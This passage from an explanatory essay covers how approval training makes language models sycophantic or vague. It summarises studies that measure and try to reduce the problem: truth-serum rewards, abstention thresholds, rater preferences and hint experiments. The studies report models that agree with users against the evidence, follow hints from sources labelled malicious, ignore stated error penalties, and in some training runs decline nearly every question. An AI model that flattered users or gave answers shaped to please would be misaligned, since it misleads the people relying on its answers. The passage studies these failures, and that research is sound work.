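The penalty c returns the agreement rate to the reference model's level, and a very large β would do the same by keeping the whole policy close to the reference model. Neither makes the answers moderate or accurate. The KL term works like an extremity penalty, but it penalizes distance from the reference model, even if that model is itself extreme. If the reference model outputs "worn" 98% of the time and the reward is the same for every answer, the trained model will also output "worn" 98% of the time for any β.

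The reference model may already be sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, and think pretraining and training on example dialogues probably contributed. A stronger KL penalty would have preserved more of that sycophancy, even where the reward model would have reduced it.

If the reference model is well calibrated, the tilt makes it less so. For example, of the pumps for which the reference model outputs "worn" with probability 0.30, 30% are in fact worn. After a tilt of R/β = 1, the trained model outputs "worn" 54% of the time for the same pumps. Approval training makes replies more moderate only if the raters reward moderation, and makes them less moderate if the raters dislike expressions of uncertainty.

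### Sampled answers and stated probabilities

The 0.54 in these examples is a frequency. If many users asked the model the same question, it would tell 54% of them that the bearing is worn. No user would see this figure, and each might get an answer that sounds certain.

If developers set the model to always give its most probable answer, as researchers often do in tests, the tilt has an abrupt effect. The model always says "sound" when the probability of "worn" is 0.30, and always says "worn" when it is 0.54. Every answer switches as the tilt rises from 0.84 to 0.85.

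Training also changes the probabilities a model states in words, because those statements are replies like any other. Suppose the reference model writes "70%" in four replies out of five and "95%" in the fifth, and raters reward "95%" because it matches the technician. With R/β = 1, the share of replies that say "95%" rises from 20% to 40%, and the average stated probability rises from 0.75 to 0.80. The formula for p does not describe this average, which depends on which figures the model was already inclined to write and how much raters like each one. The stated figure also doesn't have to match how often the model would answer "worn" if asked for a yes or no.

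### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) proposes using both the model's sampled answers and its stated predictions to train against sycophancy without human ratings or known answers. It adapts the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which Dražen Prelec devised in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores higher when it is more common than the respondents predicted.

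In the adapted version, the respondents are 64 replies that the model generates to one prompt, which includes the user's opinion. Each reply's *information score* is the logarithm of the ratio of the share of replies that gave its answer to the geometric mean of the shares predicted for that answer. Its *prediction score* is minus the KL divergence from its predicted shares to the actual ones. The reward is the sum of the two scores, and training raises the probability of replies that earn higher rewards than the rest of their group.

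To see why this can favour honesty, suppose the model's own assessment would lead it to answer "sound" in either 80% or 40% of replies, with equal prior probability. When the reasoning in a reply points to "sound", that is evidence that the share is high, so the best prediction of the share is 67%. When the reasoning points to "worn", the best prediction is 50%. If the true share is 80%, the geometric mean of the predictions is only 63%, so "sound" is surprisingly common. If the true share is 40%, "worn" is surprisingly common instead. In a large group of honest replies, a reply whose reasoning points to "sound" has an expected information score of 0.05 if it answers "sound" and −0.28 if it answers "worn" to agree with the technician.

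Mytsyk and colleagues generalize this under three assumptions. First, they assume that the replies are rational agents with a shared prior, each holding a private signal drawn from the model's honest belief. Second, they assume that one reply's signal is informative about the others. Third, they assume that sycophancy affects only the answer, so that some fraction of replies repeat the user's view regardless of their signal. They prove that honest predictions are optimal and that, in a large enough group, sycophantic answers receive a lower average reward than honest ones. They also prove that a group cannot raise its information score by agreeing on another rule for answering. These results concern rewards, and the researchers don't claim to prove that training reduces sycophancy.

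The main experiment used the new method to train SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 800 true-or-false questions and tested it on 100 others. The share of answers that changed when the prompt included a user's opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy on those prompts rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without the opinion fell by two points, which is within the noise. A simpler method that trains on correct answers did slightly better, with 1% of answers changing, and used about one eightieth of the compute. The new method is therefore mainly useful where correct answers are scarce.

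Results were weaker on the four other models tested. On the same questions, the training barely changed three of them. It reduced sycophancy in the fourth, Phi-3, but the researchers had to use the correct answers to choose by hand which version to report, because later in training the model gave the same answer with and without the user's opinion. When users pushed back repeatedly, all five models held their positions longer on average, and the improvement was statistically significant for three. The researchers ran each experiment only once, on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

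It is also unclear why the reward reduced sycophancy. Rewarding only the prediction score worked nearly as well as the full reward, although that score doesn't depend on the reply's own answer in the way the theory requires. A related scheme that uses no predictions but gives larger rewards for rarer answers worked about as well. Two versions of another scheme, which has stronger theoretical guarantees in small groups, did not. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the larger rewards for rarer answers are what matter, but note that the unsuccessful schemes also had noisier rewards.

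The reward has flaws even in theory. If all 64 replies agree with the user and predict this agreement, each earns zero and the model learns nothing, so the method can fail to correct complete sycophancy. A model that inverted every honest answer would also earn as much as a truthful one. The researchers expect ordinary models to start out honest enough to avoid this.

The test also counts every changed answer as sycophantic, even if the user's opinion was good evidence, whereas the theory allows that opinion to change the model's honest belief. Like a proper scoring rule, the reward can at best bring the report closer to the model's belief, which may be wrong.

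## Hedged wording and declining to answer

Most advisers and language models answer in sentences, not probabilities. Without lowering any number, the engineer can weaken his answer by giving a range wide enough to cover almost anything, saying the bearing is "possibly" worn, or declining to answer. Incentives affect these choices much as they affect numerical reports.

### Vaguer claims

In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) described the precision of an estimate as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A coarse estimate is more likely to be right than a fine one, but it gives the listener less information. They examined the trade-off in three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference.

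After a reading of 80°C from the good gauge, the engineer's belief about the bearing's temperature has a mean of 76°C and a standard deviation of 2.7°C. If he says "between 75 and 77", he has a 29% chance of being right. Saying "between 71 and 81" raises the chance to 94%. "Between 66 and 86" is almost certain to be right, but it may not help a mechanic decide whether to stop the pump.

Suppose a correct range scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, with 0.05 subtracted for each degree of width in either case. As he widens the range, his chance of being right grows at a rate equal to the density of his belief at the edges, so he should stop when that density falls to 0.05. With the good gauge, he says "between 72 and 80" and is 86% sure. With the poor gauge, his belief has a mean of 64°C and twice the standard deviation, but his best range, 59 to 69, is only about a fifth wider, and he is 63%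 sure of it. If the standard deviation were above 8°C, every range would have a negative expected score, so he should say nothing.

People who know little similarly sacrifice confidence. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise to make their answers. They proposed that people want an answer to meet both a minimum level of confidence and a minimum level of informativeness. Someone who knows too little can't meet both. Respondents often gave answers that fell below their own minimum for confidence rather than answers too vague to be useful, particularly when they knew little. When "don't know" was an option, they could use it to avoid this choice.

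The trade-off may also explain why people's ranges contain the truth less often than they claim, which many researchers treat as overconfidence. Yaniv and Foster applied the trade-off to such findings in a 1997 follow-up. A post co-written by Matthew Mandelkern gives the example of guessing who will win the Republican nomination, where "Trump or DeSantis" is more likely to be right than "Trump" but less informative. On this account, people can give a narrow range because they want to be useful, even if their beliefs are sound. The explanation is weaker when the question asks for a range with a 90% chance of being right, because the question already specifies how accurate the range should be.

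*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) applies similar reasoning to language models. It treats a claim as the set of possibilities the claim leaves open, so "I don't know" is the vaguest claim. A model that is not confident that Los Angeles is the largest city in the United States could output "possibly Los Angeles" or "a coastal city". The second answer is true and needs no qualification.

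Their method samples many answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning. Starting from the most common answer, it adds similar ones to form larger and larger sets, and a language model writes a claim to describe each set. The method then uses questions with known answers to find how large the sets must be to reach a chosen accuracy. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions because it answered less specifically. The factuality measure was designed not to penalize general answers, so the result doesn't mean that the smaller model's answers were more useful.

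A vague answer is a hedge only if the speaker could have given a more precise one. A range of ten degrees is about the best the engineer can do with the poor gauge. If he gives a range of twenty degrees with the good gauge, he is withholding what he knows.

### When to say nothing

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k. An agent with confidence c in its best answer expects to earn

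c − (1 − c)k

by answering. This is positive only when c is above k/(1 + k). To set the threshold at t, the examiner should therefore make the penalty t/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9.

In Case A, the engineer's best answer is "worn", with a confidence of 0.72. At a threshold of 0.75, his expected score for answering is 0.72 − 0.28 × 3, or −0.12, so he should decline. In Case B, his confidence is 0.889 and his expected score is 0.56, so he should answer. At a threshold of 0.9, he should decline in both cases.

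Under plain accuracy scoring, k is zero and guessing is never worse than declining. Someone with a 1 in 100 chance of being right expects 0.01 points from guessing and 0 from declining. According to Moon (2026) in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that grading language model tests this way rewards guessing. They proposed stating a threshold t in the prompt and scoring a correct answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. An answer then scores c on average, so it beats abstaining only when c is above t, as before.

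An engineer who declines in Case A is hedging in the sense used here, because his confidence is 0.72 and he states nothing. But the rule is designed to make him decline, and a listener who knows the threshold learns that his confidence is below 0.75. If he chose honestly at every possible threshold, his choices would reveal his exact confidence. Moon notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores of this kind.

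### Penalties stated in the prompt

A language model follows such a rule only if it declines more often as the penalty rises, and declines the questions it is least sure about. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. On school mathematics problems and harder medical and science questions, the models typically declined less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time, whatever the penalty.

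Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models how confident they were and compared each decision with the model's own estimate. When they varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, neither the stated confidence nor the rate of declining changed much. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, ten models facing penalties of 10 or more made the choice implied by their stated confidence only 12% to 62% of the time. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

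The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was too low. This improved every model's score. GPT-5-mini's average, rescaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten averages remained below zero, the score for never answering. On these questions the models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 47 to 85 percentage points on average, so even a model that answered only when its stated confidence met the threshold would have answered too often. Wang and colleagues add that a model's stated confidence may not be the belief it acts on.

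In other tests, models did respond to the threshold. In the study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models declined more often as the threshold rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 all of them scored lower than they would have by declining every question. Moon also cites work by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues in which large models responded to a stated threshold, but not accurately. GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%, which is far too cautious unless its confidence was below 10% on nearly half the questions.

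### A high rate of declining is not compliance

Moon tested whether models that decline often are following the threshold or only responding to the wording of the prompt. The main tests used 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three stages of training in each of four families. The models answered short factual questions under the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. In half of the prompts, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain".

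| | Declined at t = 0.5 | Declined at t = 0.75 | Declined at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule plus the "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect, and the threshold had almost none. Without the line, models declined slightly *less* often when the threshold was higher. An agent with fixed beliefs that obeyed the rule would never answer a question at a higher threshold that it declined at a lower one, but models did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on up to 40% for one version.

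The models might have lacked a usable estimate of their own accuracy, so Moon supplied one. The prompt gave the model's own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means obeying the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average response was 0.04. Some models' choices also depended on their own assessment of the answer, so this test didn't fully isolate their use of the threshold. Eight other models, none of them a leading commercial model and all with at most 32 billion parameters, were about as unresponsive to the threshold when answering questions with the "I abstain" line.

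The line also made the models decline too much. At a threshold of 0.5, they answered only 7% of questions. They chose those questions fairly well, since 82% of the answers were correct, compared with 35–61%, depending on the version, when the models had to answer everything. Moon compared this with an external rule that used an answer only if the model's own assessment of it, corrected using known results, was above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the rule answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy and scored higher. Moon thinks this advantage more likely came from answering more questions than from choosing them better. The rule also depended on having the right data for the correction. When Moon based the correction on one set of questions and applied it to a less familiar set, the rule scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than answering nothing would have.

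### Training models to decline

Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty into the training reward instead of the prompt, a method they call *Reinforced Hesitation*. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored a fixed negative amount. They trained separate copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each with a different penalty, on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth.

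With no penalty, the model almost never declined and was wrong about 15% of the time. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, its errors fell below 2%, and it declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles for a time, but that rate later fell back to 10%, so it had not simply lost the ability to solve them. With a penalty of 20, it learned to decline everything.

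A larger model trained on difficult mathematics problems showed a milder version of the same pattern. Raising the penalty for wrong answers from 0 to 10 cut its errors from 11.4% to 2.75%, but it then declined to answer 34% of the problems. When scored with a penalty of 10, the model trained with that penalty averages about 0.35 per problem, and the one trained without a penalty averages about -0.25. The model trained without a penalty scores higher if errors aren't penalized.

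When a model answered "I don't know", it had often failed in one attempt at a puzzle it could solve in another. Mohamadi and colleagues repeated a puzzle each time the model trained with a penalty of 1 declined to answer, and its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

Training one model to adjust its caution to the penalty stated in the prompt is harder. Mohamadi and colleagues found that such a model adjusted in the right direction but only weakly, and didn't match the separately trained models. After Moon trained a model on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%. Training on four thresholds made the model answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same sentence still made it answer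 almost everything. In these experiments, training reliably changed how cautious a model was but did not reliably teach it to apply a rule stated in the prompt.

### Informing, being kind and looking good

People also soften what they say when they are sure of it. Someone who thinks a friend's cake is terrible may say that it was "not amazing". *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) explains such remarks as a compromise between the goals of conveying information, being kind and making a good impression.

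Let s be the speaker's true opinion, in stars, and y a possible reply. In the form that Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, use, the value of the reply is

ω₁ log P(s | y) + ω₂ E(stars | y) + ω₃ log P(φ | y).

The first term is high if the listener will infer the true opinion. The second is the number of stars the listener will infer on average, which stands for how pleased she will be. The third is high if the reply suggests the balance between honesty and kindness, φ, that the speaker wants to be seen to have. The speaker chooses each reply with probability proportional to e^(αU), where U is the reply's value and α measures how consistently he picks the best one. This is an exponential tilt of a uniform distribution over replies.

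The first two terms are enough to produce indirect speech. *The alignment model of indirect communication* (2025) uses such a two-goal version to explain why someone might tell a poet that a poem was "not bad". Suppose the cake deserves one star. The listener takes "terrible" to mean one star with probability 0.90, and "not amazing" to mean anything from one to four stars with equal probability. After hearing "good", the listener expects four stars on average and gives one star a probability of 0.01. The last three columns show the value of each reply for three weights on informing, with the remaining weight on kindness.

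| Reply | Average stars inferred | Informing 0.7 | Informing 0.5 | Informing 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 1.1 | **0.26** | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| "Not amazing" | 2.5 | −0.22 | **0.56** | 1.72 |
| "Good" | 4.0 | −2.02 | −0.30 | **2.28** |

A speaker who cares mainly about informing says "terrible", one who cares mainly about kindness says "good", and one who gives both equal weight says "not amazing". The negated phrase is consistent with a poor opinion but doesn't state it. A listener who understands the speaker's motives can infer more than the phrase literally means.

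Yoon and colleagues found that the model predicted people's choices accurately, and that the version with all three goals did better than versions with fewer. People who were asked to be both informative and kind gave indirect replies about bad work more often. Impressions mattered even to people asked only to be informative, whose fitted weight on the third term was 0.62, compared with 0.44 for people asked to be kind.

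Murthy and colleagues gave the same scenarios to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and fitted the weights to their choices. When the prompt set no goal, versions that reasoned before answering projected a balance closer to pure honesty than versions that didn't. Prompts to be informative or kind moved the models in the expected directions, but further than they moved people.

When the prompt told models to make someone feel good, the fitted weights were low on informing and on kindness but high on appearance, specifically on appearing kind. The models' choices fitted a speaker who wants to seem kind more than one who wants the listener to be happy. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern as a signature of sycophancy. The result is only suggestive, because the prompt asked for pleasing replies and they did not test models known to be sycophantic for other reasons. The fitted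 weights also depend on the assumption that these three goals are the right ones for a language model.

They also followed two open models, Qwen and Llama, through preference training with two sets of feedback and two training methods. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training. Feedback that emphasized helpfulness and harmlessness led to a higher weight on kindness than feedback that emphasized truthfulness and following instructions. But the difference between Qwen and Llama lasted throughout training and seemed to matter more than the choice of feedback.

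### Whether raters reward expressed uncertainty

Training on human approval would make models hedge only if raters preferred cautious replies. The available evidence suggests that raters slightly dislike them, even though a cautious reply is less likely to be plainly wrong or to offend.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, a study of models from 2023, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave a public reward model questions about capital cities with replies that were plain ("It's..."), strengthened ("I'm certain it's...") or weakened ("I think it's..."). Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. The preference was much smaller in the human comparisons behind the reward model, where expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters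 preferred plain statements to both hedged and emphatic ones.

Listeners may take a plain statement as a confident one. In an experiment with 25 people, Zhou and colleagues found that participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that claimed certainty, but on hedged answers only about 10% of the time. A model that drops "I think" from an uncertain answer therefore sounds sure to its users, even if it never claims certainty.

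Newer data suggest the same. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. An AI system judged which reply in each pair showed more of a given trait. The researchers calculated a measure of strength, which here is the share of pairs in which people chose the reply with more of the trait, minus the share in which they chose the other.

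| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| Makes more confident statements | 0.10 |
| Acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 |

Raters favoured confidence even in PRISM, a collection of conversations about controversial and value-laden topics, where caution might seem most welcome. They also preferred more polite language there, so a preference for politeness doesn't imply one for expressions of doubt.

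Findeis and colleagues stress that these figures are correlations. Confident replies may also be more accurate, and hedged ones may come from weaker models, so raters could be responding to quality. To test how raters respond to uncertainty itself, researchers would have to vary the wording while keeping the answer the same. Even so, a reward model learns from whatever correlates with approval, and training can amplify a weak dislike of hedged replies just as it can amplify a weak preference for agreement.

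It is therefore doubtful that human feedback produces expressions of uncertainty or refusals in ordinary conversation. Ordinary preferences seem more likely to remove them. Zhou and colleagues found that base models used more weakened than strengthened expressions, while models trained on human feedback did the reverse. Human feedback more plausibly softens criticism, since feedback that emphasized helpfulness and harmlessness raised the weight on kindness in Murthy and colleagues' experiments. Raters with special instructions, such as rewarding refusals of dangerous requests, could also teach a model to decline more often. When a model says "I'm not sure", its prompt is at least as likely a cause as its raters' preferences, since a single added line made Moon's models decline nine questions out of ten.

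## Telling evidence use from sycophancy

Agreement with a user, like an expression of doubt, can have several causes. Suppose a language model takes the engineer's place in Case A. It starts with a probability of 0.30 that the bearing is worn, receives the vibration reading and the technician's 0.95, and replies 0.72. That is the honest answer, but the model may have reached it through sycophancy rather than by using the evidence.

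### One reply, three explanations

On the log-odds scale, hedging and agreement fit into one formula. Hedging divides the effect of the evidence by 1 + λ, and a reward for agreement adds a constant, t, whatever the evidence. If L is the likelihood ratio that the model applies to everything it has heard, its reply differs from its baseline reply by

shift = (log L)/(1 + λ) + t.

The anchor again cancels out. If the anchor is the prior, the baseline reply in Case A is 0.30, and the shift from there to 0.72 is 1.79 in log-odds. At least three combinations produce that shift.

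| Explanation | L | λ | t | Reply | Reply if the sensor is broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest updating | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Agreement alone, ignoring the reading | 1 | 0 | 1.79 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Agreement offset by hedging | 6 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

It takes a second question to tell evidence use from sycophancy. If the model is then told that the sensor is broken, the technician's opinion is no longer evidence, and only the honest model returns to 0.30. On a graph of the shift against log L, honest replies lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 1. Hedging makes the line flatter, and a reward for agreement raises it.

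A test therefore needs a baseline prompt with no opinion and no evidence. Changing the strength of the evidence while the opinion stays the same gives the slope of the model's response to evidence. Attributing the same opinion first to the user and then to someone else shows whether the extra shift depends on the user. The test must also vary the source's reliability, because following a reliable source is honest. Even then, a flat line could mean that the model misunderstood the evidence rather than hedged.

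### The same opinion from a stranger and from the user

BASIL varies who holds the opinion. Atwell and colleagues give each model the same evidence in three conditions and ask for its final probability in each. The prompt contains no opinion in the *abstract* condition. In the *third-party* condition, a person with a common first name believes that the outcome will occur, and in the *user* condition the prompt has "I believe" instead. The change in log-odds between the last two conditions measures the extra effect of the opinion being the user's.

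The questions concern how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether people in a given country would find it acceptable. The second measure, *Bayesian error*, is the root-mean-square gap between the model's final probability and the probability that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior and likelihoods. Both measures can be computed without knowing the correct answers.

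| Model | Shift when a stranger holds the view | Extra shift when the user holds it | Bayesian error, no opinion | Bayesian error, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.307 | 0.366 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.293 | 0.330 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.454 | 0.422 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.257 | 0.273 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.197 | 0.184 |
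| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.269 | 0.273 |

The extra shift was statistically significant in all six models, but its size varied widely. It would raise a probability of 0.72 to 0.73 in GPT-4o-mini and to 0.89 in Llama 3.2 1B. In GPT-4o-mini, a user's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.40, and a stranger's opinion raised them by 0.32. A test without the third-party condition would have made this model look five times as sycophantic.

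The comparison is fair only if the user's opinion and the stranger's are equally strong evidence. Someone who asks about her own negotiation may know more about it than a stranger does, in which case part of the extra shift is a justified response to evidence. The comparison can also underestimate sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues point out that a prompt that mentions only one opinion may suggest that the user shares it. The third-party condition may then already include some sycophancy, which the subtraction removes.

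Sycophancy can reduce a model's Bayesian error by offsetting another fault. In GPT-4o-mini, the user's opinion increased the error by 0.097 where the model had over-updated on the evidence and reduced it by 0.104 where the model had under-updated. Overall, the error fell slightly. Atwell and colleagues describe such improvements as being right for the wrong reason. They resemble the engineer's reply of 0.7225, in which agreement and hedging cancelled. Bayesian error can also count a justified response to the user's opinion as error, because its Bayesian figure uses the evidence in the prompt but gives that opinion no weight.

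Atwell and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem with training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on those of its own final probabilities that best matched Bayes' rule. The extra shift for users fell from 1.16 to 0.12, partly because the model had started to follow strangers. The shift for strangers rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total effect of a user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. When the researchers instead sampled five answers to each question, the same training raised the total effect from 0.51 to 0.77.

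### How a hint changes the answer

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how often models chose an answer instead of asking them for a probability. They gave three small reasoning models four-choice exam questions, with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)". Other versions attributed the hint to the user's friend or dog. The researchers chose the hinted answers, regardless of correctness, so that the models' probabilities of choosing them without a hint covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

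Each model answered 800 questions. Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B each produced 500 answers to every version of each question, and SmolLM3 3B produced 200. The models generated a new chain of reasoning for each answer.

The professor's hint raised the log-odds of the hinted answer by an average of 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma. The dog's hint raised them by 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, and the friend's hint had almost the same effect as the dog's. A shift of 2.40 multiplies the odds by 11, nearly twice the factor that the vibration reading warrants in Case A. In one chain of reasoning, SmolLM3 treated the dog as an expert, writing "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is."

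The average shift was nearly the same for unhinted probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. A constant shift would give a slope of 1 on a graph of hinted against unhinted log-odds, and Guo and colleagues estimated slopes between 0.92 and 1.09. This counts against a strong pull toward a fixed input, which would move a reply less if it was already near the input. On the log-odds scale, an agreement weight of μ = 0.5 would give a slope of 1/(1 + μ), or 0.67.

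The shift is constant only on average. Individual questions varied widely, and the researchers chose the range from 0.1 to 0.9 after seeing the curves. The measured shift falls near a probability of 1. Part of that fall may come from estimating probabilities by counting answers, because 500 answers are too few to distinguish 0.999 from 0.9999.

An exponential tilt also predicts that the other answers keep their proportions. Suppose the unhinted probabilities are 0.30 for the hinted answer and 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 for the rest. A shift of 2.40 raises the hinted answer to 0.825 and reduces the others to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025. When Guo and colleagues fitted a tilt to each question and source, it accounted for 95–99% of the average KL divergence between hinted and unhinted answers. The fit wasn't perfect; in Qwen, odds of 3 to 1 between two of the other answers typically became about 3.5 to 1.

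The size of the shift depended partly on the source and partly on the question and hinted answer. If the dog's hint strongly affected a model's answer to a question, the friend's hint usually did too, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.89. Guo and colleagues could therefore predict the effect of one source on a question from the effects of the other two. Their predictions had 24–35% of the error of predictions based on the source's average effect alone.

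None of this distinguishes sycophancy from the use of evidence, because Bayes' rule and a fixed reward for agreement both predict a constant shift in log-odds and unchanged proportions among the other answers.

### Where the shift could come from

Approval training produces an exponential tilt between a trained model and its reference model on the *same* prompt. The experiment compares two *different* prompts given to one trained model. Guo and colleagues connect the two comparisons with an identity:

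shift = A + B − C.

A, the *initial hint response*, is how much the hint changes the reference model's log-odds. B, the *training update*, is how much training changes the log-odds on the prompt with the hint. B equals R/β under ideal training with a constant reward for following the hint. C, the *unhinted drift*, is how much training changes the log-odds on the prompt without the hint.

Suppose the reference model answers "worn" 30% of the time without the technician's opinion and 72% of the time with it, so A is 1.79. A training update of B = 1 raises the 72% to 87.5%. If training also raises the unhinted rate to 40%, C is 0.44 and the trained model's shift is 2.35. An observer who had only the trained model couldn't tell how much of that shift came from the reward.

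Guo and colleagues did not have the training records for the three language models, so they built a much smaller network and trained it on artificial questions. They first trained it to treat one source's hints as uninformative and another's as deserving a shift of 1. Then they rewarded it equally for following either source, with a reward and penalty that would make B equal 1.67 under ideal training. Afterwards, even the uninformative source produced a substantial shift, although the informative source still had more effect.

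The network's answers to unhinted questions also changed, although this second stage included none. This drift explained much of the network's tendency to follow both sources on the same questions. The correlation between the two sources' effects fell from about 0.8 to 0.32 when the researchers added C back.

These results show that a reward for following hints can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in Qwen, Gemma or SmolLM3, and Guo and colleagues don't claim that it did. The researchers also chose which stage of training to analyse because the network's curves at that stage looked like those of the language models.

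### When the prompt states the source's accuracy

To find out how much a hint is worth, Guo and colleagues described a source whose value anyone can calculate. The prompt introduced a predictor that is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. (Here r is the source's declared accuracy, not a report.) If answer C is correct, the predictor names it with probability r. If C is wrong, the predictor names it with probability (1 − r)/3. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3r/(1 − r), and a Bayesian's log-odds should shift by

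log(3r/(1 − r)).

The shift is zero at r = 25%, where the predictor does no better than chance, and negative below that. The researchers tested Qwen and Gemma on 200 questions each.

| Declared accuracy | Bayesian shift | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
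| 99% | 5.69 | 4.31 | 1.95 |

Raising the accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the shift. It added 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma, so the slopes were about 0.25 and 0.07 instead of 1. A predictor no better than chance also multiplied the odds by about 15 in Qwen and 5 in Gemma, when it should have left them unchanged.

At 95% accuracy, Qwen's shift of 3.99 is almost exactly what Bayes' rule requires. An experimenter who tested only that accuracy would conclude that Qwen weighs sources correctly. Gemma likewise gives too much weight to bad sources and too little to good ones, and its average shift is about right at some accuracy between 50% and 75%.

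The models could move away from a hinted answer when told directly that it was wrong. The sentence "A professor thinks the answer is not (C)" lowered the log-odds of that answer by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A predictor that is never right also rules out the answer it names, but recognizing this takes one more step of reasoning, and in that case the models moved toward the named answer. Part of the failure may therefore be poor use of stated probabilities rather than a preference for agreement.

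Poor arithmetic alone doesn't explain the shifts. When the prompt attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift was still positive, at 0.44 in both models. In another test, the researchers put hints in a supposed web page and added a warning not to trust it. The warning reduced the shifts by one to two units but left them all well above zero.

All three language models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, because sampling hundreds of answers per question from larger ones would have cost too much. Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models follow the same pattern.

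### Updating on whatever the prompt contains

Tests on larger models were more encouraging. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on questions the models had answered correctly. They added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer and varied the source of the endorsement. All four models sometimes adopted the wrong answer, but far more often when it came from an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool than when it was the user's own belief. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. The researchers didn't compare these increases with the ones Bayes' rule would give, so the larger models may also respond too weakly to stated accuracy.

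When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. An unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than from a friend or another uncredentialed person, which agrees with the extra user effect in BASIL. But most of what looks like deference to users also occurs with other sources. Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is a failure of *in-context updating*, the general process by which a model revises its answers in response to information in the prompt.

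They also tested whether models agree in order to please the reader. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. In both cases, they said that the score depended only on correctness. The user's false claim had a similar effect either way, and separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer.

This result is evidence against the idea that the models adjust their answers to a watching user, but not against approval training as the origin of the behaviour. An exponential tilt raises the probability of agreeing replies to a given kind of prompt, whether or not a user is present.

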